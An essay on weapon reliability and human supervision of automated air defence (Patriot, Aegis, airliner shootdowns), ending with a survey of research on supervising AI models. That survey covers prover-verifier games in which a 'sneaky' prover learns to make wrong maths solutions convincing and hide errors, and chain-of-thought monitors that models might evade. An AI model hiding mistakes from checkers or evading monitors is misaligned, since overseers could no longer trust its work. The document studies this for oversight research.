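Many people concluded from the Gulf War that technology had transformed warfare. The M1 tank seemed to vindicate Perry in particular. In 1980 critics had singled out its turbine engine as unreliable, and Perry had told Nunn that engineers had probably already solved the problem. However, the war was a poor test of the reformers' worry about readiness, because the coalition had about five months to bring in supplies and train before it attacked.

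In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Stephen Biddle, then an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that neither technology nor skill alone can explain the result of the 1991 Gulf War. He notes that US Marines fought in 1960s tanks, without the M1's armour or thermal sights, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, M1 units had fought hundreds of mock battles against a highly skilled opposing force that used simulated Soviet tanks. The opposing force almost always won, though it had the advantage of fighting on the same ground all year.

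Skill alone doesn't explain the result either. Good armies had also fought bad ones in earlier wars, but the winners' loss rates in those wars were at least ten times higher.

Biddle argues that new technology makes an opponent's mistakes far more damaging. He takes most of his detail from the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on 26 February 1991 and named after a line on the map. An American cavalry regiment advancing through a sandstorm ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire destroyed only one American vehicle.

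The Iraqis had made two mistakes that mattered a great deal:

- They hid their tanks behind piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stood out on a flat desert, and American shells went straight through them.
- Their forward observers gave no warning. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to leave their tanks and shelter when they heard explosions, so many tanks were probably empty when the Americans arrived.

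The Americans also shot extremely well. They hit with 182 of 215 shots, or 85%, at ranges of up to 2,000 metres.

### The 73 Easting simulations

Researchers had reconstructed the battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, changing one thing at a time. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles in the real battle. In these simulations, "air supremacy" means the effect of the bombing on how many Iraqi crews were in their tanks.

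| What the researchers changed | American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Both | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in and get a warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in | Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Sand piles | About 2 |
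| Iraqis get a warning; Americans lose their sights | Air supremacy only | Sand piles | 39 |
| Americans lose their sights | Air supremacy only | Both | 16 |
| Americans lose both advantages | Neither | Both | 40 |
| Americans advance in a straggling column | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Both | More than 25 |

American losses went from 2 vehicles to almost 50 when the Iraqis corrected both mistakes, with the same technology. Thermal sights detect heat and work through blowing sand, but they can't see a tank that is completely below ground. A well-dug-in crew stays hidden until it sees a target, so the fight starts at short range and the sights lose most of their value.

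Correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis, because any remaining mistake was enough for a disaster against the full range of American technology. Against weaker technology, they could make a mistake and still do a lot of damage. Skill mattered on the American side too. A badly organised advance raised American losses more than tenfold, even with the same tanks, sights and Iraqi mistakes.

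The simulations show that you can't say how much a technology is worth without knowing how skilled both sides are. Without thermal sights, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes, but about 37 more when the Iraqis made only one, so the effects of skill and technology don't simply add up. Losses rose by a factor of 8 in one case and about 20 in the other, so the effects don't simply multiply either, though people sometimes summarise them that way.

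Biddle says that the simulation gave the Iraqis American standards of gunnery and maintenance, apart from the mistakes that the researchers put in. So "neither mistake" stands for an almost perfect defence, and the Iraqi army would have needed far more than better digging and a radio call to achieve it. The simulation roughly matched the real battle (two American vehicles lost in the simulation, one in the battle), but this is a weaker check than it looks, because the simulated Iraqis were much better soldiers than the real ones.

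The jump to almost 50 also depends on how the Iraqis dig in. Biddle assumed that each tank had a ramp, so it could stay completely hidden until it drove up to fire. The US Army ran its own version in which the tanks' turrets were always exposed, and American losses were much closer to those in the cases where the Iraqis corrected only one mistake. The Americans also followed the same route in every run. The troop's commander said he would have attacked the same way regardless, but a real regiment that was losing most of its vehicles might have stopped.

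### Biddle's critics

Four analysts published objections in 1997. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, sets out their arguments and answers them.

Daryl Press thought that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough on its own. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without losing anybody, which suggested that skill was enough. At Wadi al Batin, Iraqi tanks fired at M1s from close range and usually failed to penetrate them, which suggested that the M1s' armour was enough.

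Biddle answers that the Marines at Burqan were mainly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions, as the coalition did in most of the war's ground fighting. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between 4 and 11 hits in total, so the M1's armour was hardly tested by a skilled enemy. Even so, the Iraqis knocked out four M1s, which have much thinner armour on the sides and rear than on the front.

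Biddle also says that Press was answering an easier question. Press wanted to explain why the war was one-sided, while Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's losses were ten times lower than in earlier one-sided wars. This is a fair reply, but it narrows Biddle's claim. His evidence is about how heavy the winner's losses are, and it is less helpful for judging whether either advantage would have been enough to win.

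Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts complained that Biddle built a theory of war on a computer model of one short battle and neglected air power. They gave more weight to "situation awareness", much as automation researchers do. Biddle replies that the simulations take up about 8 of his article's 40 pages, and that air power is one of the technologies in his theory. He doubts that bombing caused the Iraqis' incompetence, because they had fought just as badly against Iran in the 1980s with almost no threat from the air. He is more sympathetic to situation awareness, but thinks Mahnken and Watts left the idea too vague to test. According to Biddle, Thomas Keaney also treated air technology as the main cause.

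The objection about a single battle is still partly right. The comparisons with the Marines, the training centre and earlier wars make it plausible that skill and technology depend on each other. But all the figures for the strength of that dependence come from 73 Easting, a battle fought in open desert during a sandstorm, where thermal sights were unusually valuable.

Biddle concludes that governments shouldn't pay for new weapons by cutting training, because "a less-skilled military is more dangerous than less-advanced technology". As in Nunn's argument, if a weapon's running costs use up the money for practice, buying it can destroy the skill that would have made it worth having. Biddle's conclusion also supports the reformers less than it seems to, since skilled crews in the simulations did far worse without their best equipment.

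### Drones in Ukraine

In a newer comparison, from the war in Ukraine, software takes over a skill that crews find hard to learn. The pilot of a first-person-view drone watches its camera feed through goggles and steers the drone into the target by hand. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote in *War on the Rocks* in 2025 that the basic course takes about five weeks and that its graduates still need a lot of experience at the front. His team hit the intended target on 43% of its flights, even though it had turned down many requests that looked unlikely to succeed.

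Other estimates are lower. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Radio jamming is a major cause. The signal also tends to fade when the pilot needs it most, as the drone drops towards the ground.

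With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch, even if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs one or two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

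This looks like Perry's elegantly simple weapon, with more complexity in the drone and an easier job for the pilot. But these are estimates from the field, and units may use the better drones on easier targets or give them to better pilots. The gain also combines the effects of good steering software and of not needing a radio link. A unit could get part of that gain without automation by controlling the drone through a long fibre-optic cable that nobody can jam. In either case, somebody still has to find the target and decide what it is.

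### Weapons that nobody can call back

All these disputes were about how often weapons are ready to fight and how well they fight. Nunn counted working aircraft, Biddle counted lost vehicles, and the drone researchers counted hits. None of them measured how often a person noticed that a machine was making a mistake and stopped it in time, so we can learn little about controllability from a good score on any of these measures.

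The missiles that Perry discussed at the hearing show that a more capable weapon can be less controllable. In Vietnam, American fighters carried the Sparrow, which homed in on radar reflections from the target. The pilot had to keep the aircraft's radar pointed at the target until the missile hit. Perry listed this among the reasons for the Sparrow's poor record, and told the Senate Armed Services Committee that with its replacement the pilot would only have to select, arm and fire. But a pilot who realised that he had fired a Sparrow at the wrong aircraft could probably spoil the shot by turning his radar away, which he could not do with a missile that finds the target by itself.

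At 73 Easting, the cavalry regiment's standard procedure was to fire at any pile of sand, whether or not anybody had identified a target behind it. This was very effective against that enemy, but it would have been a terrible rule if some of the piles had sheltered friendly troops or civilians. The Americans lost two vehicles, and Biddle reports that investigators attributed the second loss to friendly fire. Thermal sights let gunners see vehicles from much further away, but a gunner who sees a warm shape in a sandstorm can't always tell whose vehicle it is.

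Drone pilots face the same choice in the last few seconds of a flight. A pilot who sees a child or a Ukrainian uniform on the screen can still turn the drone away if it is connected by fibre-optic cable, but a drone on automatic guidance with no signal carries on towards whatever the pilot marked.

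## What automated air defence shows about supervision

The crew of an air-defence battery may spend days watching a machine that can fire by itself, ready to stop it if something goes wrong. People have supervised weapons like this since the 1980s, and investigators have studied several failures in detail. These cases are the closest military parallel to supervising an AI agent that acts unless somebody intervenes.

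### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its software follows the object as a *track* and classifies it by features such as its speed and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, the computer gives advice, but Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the crew can abort the missile in flight.

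Semi-automatic mode was a small step beyond Patriot's predecessor, Hawk, but automatic mode was a much bigger one. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States operated briefly in the 1970s. Once somebody gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. This suited nuclear missile defence, because few friendly aircraft fly at the edge of space and a wasted shot would matter far less than a missed warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets, airliners and enemy missiles can all appear on the same screen.

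Hawley's early research suggested that Patriot's automatic mode was too brittle to use against aircraft, and when the system entered service in 1984, the Army officially advised crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because intercepting Iraqi Scud missiles left no time for people to take part in each step.

The Army was delighted with Patriot's results, but it is uncertain how good they were. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, while a report for a congressional committee put the share below 9%. There were also stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper that the Army would have problems if it kept relying on automatic mode, but he couldn't persuade the people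 who developed the system and its training.

### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the software in a Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. These missiles home in on radars, so the battery seemed to be under attack. It sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

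Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment had seemed normal to the airmen. Patriot's software also defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, because programmers had based the definition on missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. Patriot's rules of engagement did too little to protect friendly aircraft.

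The UK Ministry of Defence also lists crew training and "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as causes. "Autonomous" here apparently means that the battery was working without its usual communications, not that it fired by itself. According to *Army of None*, a 2018 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) describes an American investigation that concluded that the crew that shot down the jet had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The crew made the decision to fire themselves, but all the information in front of them came from a system that the Army had trained them to trust.

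### The F-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that nothing could happen until somebody made a launcher ready. Eleven days after the first accident, on 2 April, this safeguard failed:

1. Two US Navy F-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly, but the Patriot crews hadn't matched that information to their own radar tracks.
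2. Patriot reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending.
3. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare.
4. The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Making the launchers ready removed the last obstacle, and within seconds the system fired.
5. There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor's own seeker found one of the F-18s instead, and the pilot died.

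Accounts differ on the second step. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference and thinks the F-18 was simply in the wrong place. CNA (2018), a research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy, says the software misclassified the F-18 itself.

The tactical director either didn't know that his order would cause a launch or forgot it under pressure. The standby arrangement had formally made launches depend on a person again. But he meant the order only as an instruction to get ready, and the machine responded by firing. An approval step adds no human judgement if the person doesn't realise what they are approving.

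An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair. He thinks the board judged with hindsight and that both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Patriot made 11 engagements in that war, and two of them killed friendly airmen. That is 18%, though with so few engagements the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 52%. A third accident nearly happened on 25 March, when a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 and the pilot attacked the battery.

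After a Patriot unit shot down an F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another such accident much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask for permission. In Hawley's view, the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the coalition.

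### What Hawley found

A year later, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory investigated, and the findings didn't surprise him.

The Army had told crews to trust Patriot without question, even though earlier tests had produced incidents of the same kind. The identification equipment had also performed poorly in many exercises. Pentagon reviewers were puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it.

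Automatic mode also gave crews little to do. Operators had few opportunities to influence an engagement without stopping it altogether. A supervisor who can adjust a machine's priorities or exclude part of the sky has much more reason to follow what it is doing than one who can only veto it.

After 1991 the Army put less experienced people in Patriot crews and trained them less, although RAND's study of Patriot operators had shown how much results depended on who was at the console. Training consisted largely of drills, which taught crews to carry out procedures correctly but didn't prepare them for cases the procedures didn't fit. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, regardless of the rules on human control.

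He sets out three requirements for using such systems prudently:

- **Users must accept that the system can be wrong.** They should build up trust gradually, from experience, and separately for each kind of situation.
- **Operators must be experts.** They need long, hands-on training with difficult cases that test how well they understand the system.
- **Developers must be able to change the design as they learn.** The Pentagon usually fixes the requirements at the start and leaves most of the testing until the end, when it is too late to rethink how people and machine work together.

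The Army acted on some of this. It added more oversight of decisions to fire, and it used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, the same kinds of mistake still occurred, particularly when events did not follow the script.

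Hawley doubts that even good training would be enough, because he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anybody to supervise a complex automated system reliably. This is why he places Patriot in the dangerous middle ground. But he doesn't want to go back to manual control, because people who insist on approving each shot will be overwhelmed if an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once. He warns that operators can trust a machine too little as well as too much, and that trusting it too little could be just as deadly in a mass attack.

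The operator's situation depends heavily on what is in the sky. Automatic mode may be the safest choice against 30 incoming missiles but a reckless one when two friendly jets are flying home.

### Aegis and Iran Air 655

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships and can track more than a hundred targets at once. Scharre's book describes a more flexible arrangement than Patriot's, in which Aegis crews decide in advance how the system should respond to different kinds of threat. For some threats, a person must approve each shot, and for others the system can fire unless somebody stops it. The crew can also block all firing with a switch. These settings let people make some decisions before an attack, when they have time to think.

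But good settings don't guarantee good decisions. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The computer's information was mostly right, but the crew misread it.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to join the battle. They sent warnings on military and civilian channels, but the airline pilot probably wasn't listening to those channels. Officers treated his silence as a sign of hostility, although an airliner might also fail to answer.

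The crew also believed that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's displays showed it climbing. A change of track number seems to have caused the confusion. Aegis first called the airliner 4474, then automatically renumbered it 4131 to match another ship's records, and 4474 went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, and nobody senior checked the altitude for themselves. According to Bode and Watts, he decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

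The captain also had reason to fear waiting too long. A year earlier, the captain of the USS *Stark* had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without firing, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot first. A captain who counted every life equally and compared 37 deaths with 290 would need to be about 89% sure that an aircraft was hostile before firing. But the Navy had told captains that their first duty was to their own ship, and this captain thought he was looking at a fighter, so he wasn't weighing the lives of airliner passengers against those of his crew.

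A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, didn't have Aegis but received the same data through a radio link. Its captain held his fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter, and his specialists identified its civilian code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired. This is weak evidence for simpler systems, because it is a single comparison between ships with different captains and crews, and the *Sides* was using data that Aegis had helped to provide.

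Investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It couldn't identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that. The Navy spent seven years studying what had gone wrong and redesigned parts of the display. The redesign made sense because the crew had the right altitude available and didn't see it, but some specialists still doubted that even the best crew could cope with so much information under stress.

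### Malaysia Airlines 17 and Ukraine International 752

Two later disasters suggest that automation was not the main problem, because crews who apparently did more of the work themselves still made mistakes of this kind. However, the evidence about how the weapons were operating is incomplete.

On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. A Buk battery normally has a separate command vehicle and a large radar to help its crew understand what is in the sky. This launcher was operating alone from a field in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Its crew would have seen a target at about 33,000 feet but had no link to civilian air traffic control. They probably thought it was a Ukrainian military transport. More than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down in the region in the previous four weeks,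 yet the authorities had left the airspace open to airliners.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1 system at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just left Tehran, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Commanders had repeatedly warned the crew that cruise missiles were on their way. The operator asked for permission to fire but couldn't get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had also failed to realign their radar after moving it, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the wrong direction.

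The Tor-M1 can fire automatically, but it was probably in manual mode when it shot down the airliner. An airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software probably wouldn't have confused them. If so, competent automatic classification might have prevented the disaster. But automatic firing would not necessarily have been safer, because in that mode the system can target anything it doesn't recognise as friendly.

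The five cases went wrong in different ways:

| Aircraft | Deaths | What the equipment told the crew | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | An anti-radiation missile, which was wrong | Accepted the classification and fired |
| F-18, 2003 | 1 | A ballistic missile, which was wrong | Made the launchers ready, and the system fired |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | A climbing aircraft of unknown type, which was right | Read it as a descending fighter and fired |
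| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | 298 | A target at high altitude, with little else | Probably took it for a military transport |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 176 | A nearby target, from a misaligned radar | Took it for a cruise missile and fired without permission |

The three disasters in which human judgement mattered most killed far more people than the others, but only because airliners carry more people than fighters. Nobody has counted how often crews at each level of automation correctly held their fire, so we can't calculate accident rates from these cases. They do show that having a person make the decision doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake.

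In all five cases, the crew lacked, or didn't use, a reliable second source of information about what they were shooting at. The Tornado's identification equipment sent no signal. The crew of the early-warning aircraft knew the F-18s were friendly, but the Patriot crews hadn't established a link with them. The crew of the *Vincennes* didn't check the target's altitude, the Buk's crew had no link to air traffic control, and the Tor's crew couldn't reach their commanders.

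### Whether to judge the person's role or the result

Bode and Watts studied 28 air-defence systems and argue that each new automatic feature has left people with a smaller but harder job, until their control has become meaningless in some situations. They say that because the changes came gradually, governments have accepted this arrangement without openly deciding to.

One proposal is for international law to require meaningful human control, with three conditions. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail. They must know enough about the situation, including from sources other than the system. They must be able to question the system's choices instead of just trusting them. Under the proposal, operators should also be able to call off an attack.

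These conditions fit the Patriot accidents well. But Bode and Watts selected cases that had gone badly wrong, so their cases can't show how often supervision fails, or whether it fails more often as automation increases. The shootdowns of the two airliners in 2014 and 2020 also fit the conditions, but they give little support to the argument about automation, because the air defence crews may have had too little help from machines.

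CNA argues that governments should worry less about whether a person fires the weapon and more about how many civilians and friendly troops are hurt. It points out that people who control every shot still make terrible mistakes. In Afghanistan, misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces. In one case, soldiers attacked people they mistook for men with a weapon, killing one girl and wounding four others who were cutting grass with sickles. In Iraq in 2003, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties in CNA's count, and at least ten Marines died in a single attack by American aircraft.

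CNA points out that forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties by making decisions earlier. Before an operation, the forces studied normal life in the area and placed troops where they were less likely to need heavy weapons. Soldiers then had fewer judgements to make during the operation, and the missions seem to have been no less effective. The same approach applies to the F-18. Planners could have set up agreed routes for returning aircraft or put the Patriot battery somewhere else, and neither measure would have required anyone to recognise a false track in a few seconds.

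This is good advice for supervisors of any fast machine. It doesn't show that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people, because CNA compares human decisions with a better result, not with a machine's decisions. The three airliners are also strong evidence against CNA's claim that civilians are rare or easy to identify in air defence.

Judging a system by its results is also difficult when accidents are rare, and one safer than Patriot might go through a whole war without producing enough data. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives a reason to keep a person involved even if the machine is usually more accurate. A faulty machine can repeat its mistake until somebody stops it. If it fires at a wrong target every 20 seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to understand the problem, it will fire about three times in that minute. Every other machine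 with the same software may be making the same mistake. People also make mistakes, but a thousand people are unlikely to make the same one at the same moment.

Scharre argues that the possible damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long it takes to correct a failure. Requiring a person to approve each shot therefore limits the damage, though less than it seems to if that person relies on the machine to find out whether the last shot was a mistake. Approval is still worth requiring because outside evidence, such as a call from a pilot's base, can arrive between shots.

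### Software that learns its own rules

Patriot and the original Aegis follow rules that programmers wrote. So after Patriot shot down the Tornado, investigators could find the definition of an anti-radiation missile, see that it was too broad and recommend a narrower one. Newer targeting software often learns from examples, and its developers may be unable to point to the rule behind a particular mistake. They can retrain and retest the software, but they can't be sure they have removed the cause.

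ARI, an American advocacy group, made this argument in April 2026. It added that learned software can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. The Pentagon's Maven system, which picks out objects in images, had learned mostly from pictures of the Middle East. It worked poorly in Ukraine until developers added images from there. An enemy can also cause such failures deliberately. Researchers have made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting pieces of tape on it.

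The difference between the two kinds of software matters more to engineers than to the person at the console. Patriot runs on more than 3.5 million lines of code. Somebody could in principle trace its logic, but that did not help a lieutenant with a minute to decide. Patriot's failures also surprised its operators, though engineers already knew about some of the weaknesses.

Hawley's first two requirements therefore apply to learned systems too, but they are harder to meet if each update changes which cases the machine handles badly. When Patriot's rules changed, instructors could tell crews what was different, whereas someone has to test a retrained system to find out what changed.

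### American policy

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. ARI still cited the 2023 version as current in April 2026. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

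What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems that people supervise from this approval, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or mass attacks, as long as they don't target people. This exemption is close to Hawley's view of when high automation is justified.

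The flexibility is sensible, but it makes the standard hard to enforce. Hawley saw the same problem with an older requirement for "positive human control" over missile defences. Nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice officials considered the requirement met if somebody was at the console. The pressure to move quickly has also grown. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, published a strategy for adopting AI at "wartime speed".

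ARI wants Congress to set a firmer minimum by law. People would get at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon used lethal force, though commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it. Before the Pentagon bought their software, developers would also have to show where it works and how it fails.

The second proposal would address more of what went wrong with Patriot. ARI says that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, but British investigators put it at about a minute. That is 12 times the proposed five-second minimum, and the crew still fired. They needed to know that the software defined threats too broadly and that a friendly aircraft might not answer an identification signal. ARI accepts that time alone isn't enough. Its five-second rule would also exempt defensive systems that have to react immediately, which would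 probably include Patriot in the mode it was using when it shot down the F-18.

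## Whether AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable

People can ask a language model to show its working, and many recent models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. A supervisor who reads it can check the steps as well as the result. In this respect, a language model is easier to supervise than older machines such as the Patriot battery, which an operator can't ask why it has classified an aircraft as a missile. But developers train models mainly to produce correct results, and that training can change what the models write in the chain of thought.

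### Correct answers that are hard to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written solutions, and trained it further by rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

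The researchers showed solutions to contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The contractors became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary for general readers, reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors with the heavily trained model's solutions as with those from less trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a supervisor is most useful.

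The training rewarded right answers regardless of how easy they were to read, so the model's writing could become obscure even though obscurity itself was never rewarded. People given more than 45 seconds might have coped better, but a supervisor with a long queue of requests often has no more time than that.

### What readable solutions cost

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to get readable solutions back with a *prover-verifier game*. The prover is the large model that solves the problems. The verifier is a much smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the computing power, which stands in for a human reader. Training goes in rounds:

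1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so the same tricks stop working, and start the next round.

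In one problem, a man is five times as old as his daughter Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. Aliya is 3, so the man is 45. In the first round, the sneaky solution gives five times nine as 36. By the third round, the arithmetic is correct, but the solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three and arrives at 75, an error that a hurried reader could easily miss.

Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

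Making the model readable limited its gain in accuracy, an effect researchers call a *legibility tax*. The readable model gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report final scores of 60% for the readable model and 80% for the other.

If each of those models attempts 1,000 problems, the readable one makes 400 mistakes and the other makes 200. If readers miss 20% of the mistakes in clear solutions and 40% in obscure ones, 80 mistakes go unnoticed with either model, and the readable model gives 200 fewer right answers. On these assumptions, readability doesn't make the answers safer. The contractors' errors included rejecting correct solutions, though, so the real share of missed mistakes may not have doubled as this example assumes.

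Models may not have to lose accuracy to make their solutions easy to check. Kim and Lee let one model solve problems without restricting how it did so, then trained a second to rewrite the solutions in a form that a weak verifier could check. With small, older models, the solver got 57.0% of a set of test problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%.

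This kind of translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer would be worse than an obscure one. Kim and Lee reversed the reward in those cases so that the translator wasn't rewarded for making a wrong answer more convincing than usual. They didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. They suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to think before writing its proof.

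The gap between the two models also mattered. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover didn't work either, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. The researchers may not have found the right settings. But if a verifier can be too weak to learn the job at all, this method will eventually stop helping people as models improve.

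All these experiments used school maths, where the researchers already knew the answers, so they could reward a model for correct answers without trusting its explanations. This is rarely possible for an economic report.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A clear solution lets the reader check a model's answer, but it may not show how the model reached that answer. That is fine for a maths problem, but someone supervising an agent also wants to know what it is about to do and why, preferably before it takes an irreversible action.

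*Monitorability* is how well a supervisor can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought and actions. The supervisor is often another AI model, called a monitor, because people can't read everything a large number of agents write.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured two parts of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the model's written reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They wrote instructions that let any capable language model grade both, and checked that the grades fell when they deliberately damaged the text. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. The method measures how models reason by default, so Emmons and colleagues say that developers still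 need separate tests of models trying to evade a monitor.

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether a monitor could draw correct conclusions about a model's behaviour. In one type of test, they changed the question, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to work out whether the change had affected the model's answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the method the model had used, or say whether the output had some property, such as a hidden flaw.

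A monitor's score is the share of real cases it flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. For example, a monitor that flags 90% of real cases and passes 80% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it passes no innocent cases, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25.

The researchers found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasons at length can often perform as well as a large one that reasons briefly, and tends to be easier to monitor. But it needs more computing power overall, and the researchers call this extra cost the *monitorability tax*. If the large model did a job for $1.00 and the smaller one did it equally well for $1.40, the tax would be 40 cents. Unlike the legibility tax in the maths experiment, the monitorability tax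 requires more money and time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

This supports the case for simpler systems when the simpler system does the same work and only costs more to run. It doesn't help when no smaller model can do the job. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to improve models' reasoning, had not reduced monitorability much at the scale used at the time.

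### GPT-6 Astra

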